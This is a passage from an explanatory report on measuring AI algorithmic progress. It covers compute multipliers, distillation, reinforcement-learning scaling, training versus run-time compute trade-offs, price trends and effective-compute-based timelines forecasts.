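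Busbridge and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from experiments with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation used compute more efficiently than ordinary training when the teacher already existed or had other uses, but not when the teacher had to be trained for a single student. Even when the teacher's training compute was not counted, the advantage disappeared once the student was trained with enough compute, so a multiplier measured on a short run would be too high for a long one.

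Using more compute to train the teacher does not always help either. Busbridge and colleagues found that students eventually got worse as their teachers improved. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports mixed results with teachers weaker than their students. One student trained this way did between 1.3% worse and 11.5% better than with ordinary training, depending on the test.

A student's data multiplier can leave out the teacher's contribution in the same way. If the teacher read ten trillion tokens and the student reads only its answers, the student's small training set does not show that training needs less text overall. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by giving teachers and students the same 200 million tokens. They distilled an ensemble of eight models into one model the size of each member, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. The student takes less compute to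 run than the ensemble, but its developer first had to train all eight teachers.

Distillation normally brings catch-up progress rather than frontier progress, but it may also contribute somewhat to frontier progress when text is scarce. Kim and colleagues used a 300-million-parameter model to generate extra text, then trained a new model of the same size on both the original and the generated text. The new model's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained without generated text. This improvement didn't require training a larger teacher. However, the experiment used only 200 million tokens, so it is weak evidence about models trained on trillions.

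## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and scaffolding

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model, teach it to use tools and put software around it. Until recently these steps took little training compute, so their benefits appeared almost entirely in the compute multiplier.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Tom Davidson and colleagues, estimates such benefits as multiples of training compute. The researchers ran no experiments of their own. When comparing a small improved model with a larger one without the improvement gave no exact figure, they sometimes assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. For example, one group trained a checking model to judge every step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer, which raised scores by 8 percentage points. A model with about 200 times the compute had scored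 20 points higher, so the multiplier is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

Most of the techniques they examined had a multiplier above 5 on at least one test, and the extra training typically took less than 1% of the pretraining compute. But the gains varied greatly between tests:

| Technique | A large gain | A small gain | Run-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | None on translation | Unchanged |
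| Looking up similar text | 43 on Wikipedia articles | Almost none on two other collections | Up to 1.1 times |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on a set of language tests | About 2 on two other tests | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 67 on a letter-joining puzzle | About 9 on school mathematics | About 10 times |
| Training on human examples and ratings | Over 3,900 at following instructions | None on many language tests | Unchanged |

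Toolformer did not improve at translation even though one of its tools was a translator.

The largest figures are the least reliable. The figure of 3,900 is the product of a factor of 30 for human examples and a factor of 130 for reinforcement learning from human ratings. It is valid only if both gains hold at model sizes where nobody measured them. The test also favoured reinforcement learning, because human judges scored the answers and the model had been trained to please them.

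The straight-line assumption can produce even larger numbers. Google fine-tuned its PaLM models on scientific papers with the formulas kept intact. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat the original 540-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, so the multiplier was above 67. The straight-line assumption gives 1,700, or 1.2 million if the model also answers each question many times and submits the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the corresponding multipliers are 5 and 6. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. A huge multiplier may only mean that extra pretraining barely helps on that test.

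### The step to reasoning models

In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1.

Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models at different amounts of pretraining compute. They found the amount of compute at which the curve matched o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the ratio was about 9. Other tests and pairs of models gave ratios from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts.

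The pairs are partly guesswork. OpenAI may have built the later reasoning model o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and the estimates for Anthropic assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet differs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in its reasoning training. The curve may also make the gain look too small. OpenAI's later ordinary models had better recipes as well as more compute, so the curve exaggerates what compute alone would achieve.

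Claude 3.7 Sonnet's multiplier was four times as high on a mock math competition as on GPQA Diamond when the model could use up to 64,000 tokens for reasoning. Reasoning produced essentially no gain on about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, but it raised scores on most of the others by more than 5 percentage points. The tasks that barely benefited included writing fiction and guessing where a photograph was taken.

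Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning helps most when a computer can easily check the answer, because that gives reinforcement learning a clear signal. Reasoning models also do well on a test of creative, open-ended answers, so the pattern has exceptions. But benchmarks tend to consist of checkable questions, so the share of real work that gains nothing from reasoning could be well above 10%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended reasoning, so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of the training from that of longer reasoning. They found that the two contributed about equally. Because the effects multiply, each would account for a factor of about 3.2 in a tenfold gain. Even without extended reasoning, the model wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain credited to training may come from longer answers.

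### Where reinforcement learning levels off

A single multiplier for "reasoning training" does not account for how much of that training a developer does. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used reinforcement learning compute equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

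To measure what such increases bring, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and a program checked the answers. The researchers tracked the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems kept out of the training, and fitted this curve:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R$ is the share of correct answers, $R_0$ is its starting value and $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. $A$ is the ceiling on $R$, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

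The usual alternative is a power law, $R = A - D/C^B$, where $D$ is a constant. It also has a ceiling, and the two formulas are nearly identical at high compute. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, however, the power law flattens from the start, while the S-shaped curve gets steeper before it flattens. A power law fitted to the steep middle of the S-shaped curve can therefore place the ceiling much too high.

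The longest run took 100,000 chip-hours and levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to its results between 1,500 and 50,000 chip-hours predicted a ceiling of 100%, which fell to 74% when the results before 5,000 chip-hours were left out. An S-shaped curve predicted 64.5% with or without those early results.

The ceiling also depends on the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues made the last step of the model's calculations more precise, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Suppose, for simplicity, that the old and new versions differ only in their ceilings. To reach a score $R$, the old version then needs

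$$m = \left(\frac{A_{\text{new}} - R}{A_{\text{old}} - R}\right)^{1/B}$$

times as much reinforcement learning compute as the new one. With $B = 2$, close to the value for the best recipe, the multiplier is 1.3 at a score of 40%, 2.3 at 50% and 9.5 at 51.9%. At 52% and above there is no multiplier, because the old version never gets there.

Some changes slow learning at first but let the model reach a higher level of performance in the end. Allowing one model to write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress, but it eventually overtook the version with the shorter limit. A developer who compared the two in a short run would find a multiplier below 1 for the longer limit and might reject it.

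The value of a change also depends on what it is combined with, as in the Transformer ablations. Adding the precision fix to a basic recipe raised the ceiling by 9 points, but removing it from the finished recipe hardly changed the ceiling for a model of the same size. Khatri and colleagues kept the fix because it helped a larger model.

Some runs don't level off within the range that researchers can test. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, and the fits were almost indistinguishable. When they continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics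 and code levelled off.

The straight line must eventually stop fitting, since no score can exceed 100%, but a developer cannot tell from a good fit to early results when that will happen. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics, the main subject of both runs.

### Adding reinforcement learning to pretraining

Training compute is a total, so it counts a FLOP of reinforcement learning the same as a FLOP of pretraining. This mattered little when post-training took less than 1% of the total, but it matters more now. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI chose to scale up post-training on a smaller model.

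Suppose reinforcement learning brings half its possible gain when it uses 4% as much compute as pretraining, and that $B$ is again 2:

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining compute | Total, with pretraining as 1 | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.04 | 50% |
| 8% | 1.08 | 80% |
| 16% | 1.16 | 94% |
| 32% | 1.32 | 98.5% |
| 64% | 1.64 | 99.6% |

Going from the first row to the second raises total compute by about 4% and produces 30% of the maximum gain from reinforcement learning. Going from the fourth row to the fifth raises total compute by 24% and produces about 1% of that maximum. Total compute therefore badly understates the early gains and overstates the later ones.

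Adding would still be wrong if reinforcement learning never levelled off. Suppose a model's score is

$$S = a \log P + b \log Q + \text{constant},$$

where $P$ is pretraining compute and $Q$ is reinforcement learning compute. Raising $Q$ tenfold then has the same effect as multiplying $P$ by $10^{b/a}$. The combined measure is $P \times Q^{b/a}$, a product instead of a sum. If $b$ is half of $a$, ten times as much reinforcement learning is worth about 3.2 times as much pretraining. Yet if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total, the FLOP count rises by only 9%.

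The ceiling probably also depends on pretraining. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and surpassed its performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer whose model is near its ceiling may therefore gain more from a better pretrained model than from further reinforcement learning.

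Researchers could in principle estimate a separate multiplier for each of the two kinds of compute, much as Solow allowed one for each input, but outsiders lack the data. Ho writes in a review for Epoch AI that developers publish too little about post-training compute to establish a trend, and that existing estimates of yearly progress don't fully capture gains from post-training.

### One model with two scores

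A scaffold can raise a model's score without further training. Davidson and colleagues describe one that lets a model try several solutions to a programming problem, test them and reflect on its failures. GPT-3.5 with this scaffold beat GPT-4 with only a simple prompt. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so the scaffold's multiplier is above 10, though it used roughly 80 times as much compute at run time.

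They could not calculate multipliers for many scaffolds. A program that only turns text into text cannot play Minecraft or operate a chemistry robot, however much compute went into it, so there is no baseline to compare with. They suggest comparing scaffolds with one another instead.

The choice of scaffold can greatly affect scores even when every version can attempt the task. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the scaffold that had helped GPT-3.5 with programming scored 71, while an earlier scaffold, ReAct, scored 32. With simple prompts and no scaffold, GPT-4 scored only 15 points more than GPT-3.5, despite having about ten times the training compute. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the 39-point difference between the two scaffolds is equivalent to using 10^(39/15), or about 400, times as much training compute. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate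 very uncertain because they based the line on only two models.

Changing the scaffold does not change a model's training compute, but the two scores imply different figures for its effective compute. The model therefore has no single figure for effective compute, even if the true factor is far below 400.

Effective compute measured by task scores therefore describes a system made up of a model, its scaffold and its run-time settings. Comparisons between developers are fairer when the models share a scaffold. Measuring what a model can do at its best requires the best scaffold available. Reporting the scaffold with the score does not fully separate its contribution from the model's, because a developer can train a model to work well with a particular scaffold.

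### New abilities or greater efficiency

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists several advances that Byrnes considers important but "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". They include training on human ratings, long reasoning, the ability to handle images and sound, and tools. If he is right, an effective-compute multiplier is the wrong kind of measure for any of them.

A compute multiplier exists whenever the baseline could reach the same score with more compute. For example, a small model with reasoning training can match a larger one without it, and the multiplier is the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's. GPT-4o already answered many GPQA Diamond questions correctly, and models without reasoning training improve on that test as their compute grows, so the estimated multiplier of 9 for o1 is meaningful, though uncertain.

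The reply fails for some items on Byrnes's list. More pretraining would not enable a text-only model to label a photograph, or a model without internet access to look up this morning's news.

Reinforcement learning is a harder case because a model may already be able to solve a problem but do so very rarely. Cheng and colleagues tested this by allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, training their Qwen model on mathematics raised the share of problems it solved at the first attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%. Within 1,024 attempts, the model solved 34% of problems before this training and 51% after it. Much of the ability was already there, and the training mainly made success more frequent.

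In competition mathematics, the trained models often did better than their starting models with one attempt but worse with 1,024. The same training can therefore have a multiplier above 1 for a user who wants one answer and below 1 for a user who can check a thousand. Results also depended on the starting model. Training on the same mathematics problems changed Qwen's and Google's Gemma's scores in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

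Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies the Qwen model used before and after training, sampling 16 answers to each of 240 questions each time. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the earlier 16. The original model may already have used those strategies occasionally, since a sample of 16 answers would miss a strategy used 2% of the time in about 72% of cases. The researchers prove that, in a simplified model, changing only how often existing strategies appear can widen or narrow the range of problems solvable in a fixed number of attempts.

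The reply to Byrnes is therefore mostly right about reasoning, because the baseline usually has some of the ability and its scores rise with compute. Byrnes is right about images and most tools. In some intermediate cases, the gain is so large that the baseline would need more text than exists to match it. Ho and Berg accept that the matching pretraining run may then be purely fictional. A company could plausibly attempt the run implied by a tenfold gain over GPT-4o, but not the one implied by a 1.2-million-fold gain on a mathematics test.

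## Compute spent when the model runs

A trained model can often give better answers if it uses more compute on each question. It can reason for longer before answering, or make many attempts and submit the best one. Game-playing programs also use search, in which the software uses the model to estimate how promising each possible next move is, then looks further ahead from the best ones.

The value of repeated attempts depends on how easily someone can check the results. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 1% of its attempts. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, and automatic tests can identify the program that works. If no such test exists, the developer has to select an answer another way, such as taking the most common one. Extra attempts then stop helping once the most common answer is clear, even if it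 is wrong.

### Trading training for run-time compute

Since training and run-time compute both improve performance, a developer can often use more of one and less of the other. When training compute is plotted against run-time compute, the combinations that reach the same score form a curve of equal performance.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, drew such curves for Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks to play it and saved copies at different stages of training. Some of these copies then played on a nine-by-nine board with searches of between 1 and 512 positions per move. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the run-time compute. Within the range where this rate holds, the level of play depends only on

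$$\text{training compute} \times (\text{run-time compute})^{0.85},$$

because $15^{0.85}$ is about 10.

The result surprised Jones, who had thought of run-time compute as much cheaper than training compute and did not expect one to replace the other so easily. On reflection, Jones suggested that the key difference is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. The trade has a limit, because a program cannot search fewer than one position. At Jones's rate, about 34 times as much training would make up for cutting the search from 64 positions to one.

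Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, extended this work to other methods for Epoch AI. They estimated the widest range over which each method gives a reasonably efficient exchange:

| Method | Range in training compute | Range in run-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Search in Hex | 40-fold | 40-fold |
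| Removing unimportant parameters and retraining | About 10-fold | About 10-fold |
| Many attempts, costly to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

The exchange rate between training and run-time compute can also change within these ranges. In Hex, weak players needed about 40 times as much run-time compute to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. Near perfect play, a 40-fold increase in training compute reduced run-time compute only about 13-fold. At perfect play, more training could not reduce run-time compute any further, because larger networks could not play perfectly without search.

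Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in the millionfold range in the last row. The range comes from programming problems and extends their formula over twice the range of the data. On an easier mathematics test, extra attempts eventually stopped helping, even though a computer could check the answers. For most language tasks, they expected 10 to 100 times as much run-time compute to replace about a factor of 10 in training compute, except when the task needs facts or skills that the model lacks.

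A more recent comparison is consistent with this. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, groups models by training compute and compares how many tokens each group needs to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. One group needed 111,300 tokens, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The ratio of inference compute is probably smaller, since models with less training compute tend to be smaller and use fewer FLOP per token.

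### When two models change places

If performance depends on the run-time budget, a model's ability is a curve and a benchmark score is one point on it. Suppose models A and B have the same size and the same training compute, but different recipes. Model A knows more, while model B makes better use of long reasoning. Suppose also that ten times more training compute would add 10 points to model A's score at any budget:

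| Tokens per question | Model A's score | Model B's score | Multiplier of B's recipe over A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 30% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 50% | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 70% | 10 |

Model B overtakes model A at about 21,500 tokens. The multiplier rises a thousandfold from the top row to the bottom, without any retraining of either model. A tester would conclude that model B's developer had wasted 99% of its compute if the token budget were small, but had found a tenfold improvement if it were large.

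Cheng and colleagues found that the ranking of real models sometimes changes in this way when the number of attempts at mathematics problems rises from one to 1,024.

### Longer tasks need bigger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured these curves for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI raised the number of tokens an agent could use and recorded how its results changed. About 8% of AISI's short hacking challenges were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On two sets of software tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can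 check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

AISI then compared the tokens a task needs with the time a skilled person would take. The data covered 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, and 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks. For each task, AISI used the lowest number of tokens with which any agent had solved it, so that wordy models would not distort the result. The tokens needed rose with human time roughly as a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, which means that a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

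AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. From a minute to an hour, tokens rise roughly a thousandfold while task length rises 60-fold, which is a steeper increase than the exponent implies. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, so the exponent is a poor guide to how many tokens any one task needs.

A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. If an agent needed a million tokens for each hour a task takes a human, it could not finish a three-hour task on a budget of 2.5 million tokens, however able it was. One of AISI's tests was a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

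Letting a model use more tokens greatly increases its measured ability. AISI estimates an 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models on the hacking tasks, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For an earlier model, the same increase in tokens raised it from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Both horizons rose six- or sevenfold, while the newer models' lead grew only from 3-fold to 3.5-fold.

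The token budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. Over the past year, AISI's trend line for the best models was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A difference of that size would turn a doubling every eight months into a doubling every five. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks.

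### How much of the gain came from longer reasoning

Ho and Berg's even split of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain between training and longer reasoning did not adjust for the longer answers it wrote with extended reasoning switched off. Toby Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, used the same data to correct for this. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different answer lengths. He then measured how far below the line Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell at its own answer length. He credited that gap to training and the rest of the gain to longer reasoning:

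| Test | Gain at the same length, in points | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock mathematics competition | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares depend on the order of the changes, as data's share of progress did in the crossed experiment. Ord first measures the gain from training with answers kept at the old length, then lengthens the answers. If the older model had written 30 times as much, it might have gained very little, because training taught the newer one to use long reasoning well. His figures still show how much of the gain would remain if testers held answer length fixed, which is the figure needed for a compute multiplier.

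Ord is concerned about the cost of run-time compute. A developer pays for training once but pays for run-time compute every time someone uses the model, so reasoning 30 times as long makes each answer about 30 times as expensive. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argues that more reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for run-time compute. On OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times as much run-time compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

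He also estimates that a 100-fold increase in pretraining, roughly the step between successive GPT models, is worth a 1,000-fold increase in run-time compute, and therefore a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning. This is an educated guess, and it is very sensitive to the exchange rate between pretraining and run-time compute. With Jones's rate, the 1,000 becomes 15², or 225, and the million becomes about 50,000.

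Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer answers, but doubts that the extra cost lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year.

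The reply also questions the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its chart, so Ord had to infer the slopes from a few points. In smaller experiments, one reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with compute as another. Epoch AI also has reservations about its own argument, because very small models may never be able to do some kinds of work, and distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

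Much of this disagreement arises because Ord tracks the cost of using the best model available, while Epoch AI tracks the cost of a fixed level of ability. A customer who always wants the best model may therefore keep paying more even as last year's level of ability keeps getting cheaper.

Rising cost per task is also less worrying if the tasks are getting bigger, as Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026). Suppose an agent costs $2 to run on a task that would cost $50 in human labour, and a later agent costs $40 to run on one that would cost $1,000. The cost per task has risen 20-fold, but both agents cost 4% as much as a person. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, though his graphs use invented data. AISI's exponent gives his view some support, because the minimum number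 of tokens needed for a task rose no faster than the time a human would need.

### Prices as a second axis

Outsiders rarely know how much compute a model uses per answer, but they can see its price. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens that models used on benchmarks by the lowest price on offer, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell, using the models that offered the best scores for their price:

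| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock mathematics competition | 11.7-fold | 5.2 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The interval for software is wide enough to include no fall, because it is based on only 13 data points. Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues explain how this cost can rise while prices fall. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much run-time compute, the record score costs ten times more.

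Among the models with the best value for money, scores on GPQA Diamond would have risen about half as fast at constant cost. The slowdown was much smaller on the other two benchmarks. But among the seven models that had set records on GPQA Diamond, adjusting for cost did not change the rate. The data therefore do not show how much of the progress among the highest-scoring models came from higher spending.

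To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps profit margins low, and adjusted for cheaper chips. The cost of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score still fell 3.2-fold a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.8. But when they included all such models instead of only those with the best value for money, the estimated cost rose slightly each year.

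The 3.2 figure is close to some estimates of the yearly compute multiplier, but it measures the fall in the cost of running models, while the multiplier concerns training. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes attributes most of that fall to distillation, which can make a model cheap to run even if its teacher model took enormous compute to train. Some forecasts still combine the two kinds of figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 3.2 half the weight in its estimate of efficiency progress and divides the rest among three other measures.

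In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracks the whole market instead of the cheapest models and finds that the price of a given level of capability fell much more slowly. Zhu estimated each model's capability from many benchmarks and calculated how the price per token changed at constant capability. This price fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price did not fall, but buyers got more for their money because new models were more capable at similar prices.

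Six of the benchmarks showed signs that newer models might have seen the questions in training. Removing them barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. But it reduced the estimated yearly fall in the logarithm of price by 0.40 and 0.51 under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error. For comparison, the headline estimate of a 40% fall in price per year is a fall of 0.51 in the logarithm. This supports Lewis's point that a reliable ranking does not measure how far apart models are, which matters for effective compute because a compute multiplier depends on those distances.

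A lower price per token does not necessarily mean a lower price per task, because newer models may use more tokens. Zhu could not establish whether the price per task fell, because the only token counts came from July or August 2026 and had to be applied to earlier months. The counts also covered only 14 of the 87 models in a study by Emberson and Roodman, which reports a thirteenfold yearly fall in the cost of completing tasks. Zhu's data therefore neither confirm nor refute that figure. Both studies also use list prices, which exclude private discounts and can change with competition even when the compute stays the same.

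### Fixing the run-time budget

The simplest repair is to state a run-time budget, $I$, and define the multiplier at that budget:

$$f_{\text{new}}(C, I) = f_{\text{old}}(mC, I).$$

The sixth premise then holds by construction. In the example of models A and B, the multiplier would be 0.32 at 10,000 tokens and 10 at 100,000 tokens, so the two figures would no longer conflict.

Comparing models at a fixed inference budget requires choosing a unit for the budget, such as tokens, FLOP or dollars. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about ten times as many FLOP per token as one with 10 billion, so an equal number of tokens gives the larger model about ten times the compute, while equal FLOP lets the smaller model generate about ten times as many tokens. A budget in dollars is closer to what customers care about, but a fixed sum buys more compute each year.

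A small budget does not show what newer agents can do on long tasks. With a large one, an old recipe's scores may level off long before the budget runs out, and the new model may reach a score that the old recipe could not match with any amount of training. The stated budget can also favour one recipe over another. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that when a model will make many attempts at each question, the best use of compute is to train a smaller model on more text than the usual rule recommends.

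Fixing a budget also makes new results hard to compare with older ones. Many published scores come without token counts, so nobody can tell what budget the model had. Retesting the old models is expensive, since a single run of SWE-bench Verified can cost thousands of dollars for some models.

Including run-time compute in the index, as the formula for Hex does, would avoid having to choose a run-time budget. But it requires a single exchange rate between run-time and training compute, and the rate varies too much between tasks. A thousandfold increase in run-time compute might replace a large amount of training compute for programming problems that have automatic tests, but almost none for HealthBench.

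AISI recommends reporting the whole curve. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model complete harder tasks. Testing at those budgets would show what each model can do at its best, but the budgets would differ between models, so one that needs $1,000 per task could look equal to one that needs $10.

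## What forecasts lose without a single index

Forecasters use effective compute to estimate when AI will reach a milestone, such as automating all programming, from things they can project, such as spending on chips and the size of research teams. More compute and research raise effective compute, which determines how capable the best models are and therefore when they reach the milestone. The forecast is only as reliable as the least reliable of these steps.

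### From the brain to benchmarks

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which based its compute requirement on the human brain, gave a median date of 2050 for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI cites an argument by the writer Scott Alexander that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept the brain comparison and added a feedback loop. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more research tasks, and the extra research raises effective compute further. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything) in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected, and newer data move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025),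 a similar model that also simulates the wider economy, gives 2034 with its median settings.

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 bases its forecast on a benchmark rather than the brain. Its main early milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company. The model defines effective compute at any date as the training compute that today's training process would need to match the best models of that date. It estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires by taking METR's trend in time horizon, converting the dates into effective compute, and extending the line until the horizon is long enough.

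Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, also rises with effective compute in the model. That single number therefore determines when AI can write the code, when it can direct the research and, very roughly, when it surpasses experts at everything else.

### How large a step GPT-5 was

In the model, effective compute rises 10,000-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This figure was defended against the suggestion that a modest increase in run-time compute could account for much of the gain. In METR's tests, GPT-4o levelled off at tasks of about ten minutes, while GPT-5 got past two hours. GPT-5 had no cost advantage on ten-minute tasks, but no practical amount of run-time compute would have let GPT-4o catch up on two-hour tasks.

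This is a good argument that run-time compute cannot replace a better model on hard tasks, but it doesn't establish the figure of 10,000. On the capability scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, GPT-5 scores 1.05 above GPT-4. With the average Llama slope of 0.168, that gap corresponds to $\exp(1.05/0.168)$, or about 520, times as much compute. The slopes of the individual Llama families give estimates from 190 to 6,300 times.

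GPT-5 came out about 2.4 years after GPT-4, so effective compute grew roughly 46-fold a year by the first estimate and 14-fold by the second. Part of the difference may be real, since GPT-5's advantage is greatest on long tasks and many of the 38 benchmarks consist of short questions.

### From time horizon to a date

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), Thomas Kwa found that one parameter in the AI Futures Model could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less effective compute than the one before.

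As a simplified example, suppose effective compute grows steadily, the horizon is now about five hours, and the next doubling takes six months. A horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, is then five doublings away, and a horizon of 100 years of work is about fifteen away.

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to a 100-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
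| 10% shorter | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| The same | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 10% longer | 3.1 years | 15.9 years |

The parameter hardly matters if one month is enough for an Automated Coder, but it matters more than almost anything else if 100 years are needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, says he doesn't know which is closer to the truth. With his other settings fixed, replacing an accelerating trend with a steady one delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. A steady trend at the recent pace of one doubling about every four months puts it in 2030.

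The authors prefer an accelerating trend because they expect AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. The horizon would then be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. But a horizon can rise sharply while the underlying abilities keep improving at the same pace, so this is mainly an argument about the measure. It affects the forecast date for an Automated Coder only if one needs such a long horizon.

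The horizon is also uncertain. METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The trend over several years is more dependable than any one model's estimate, because horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude.

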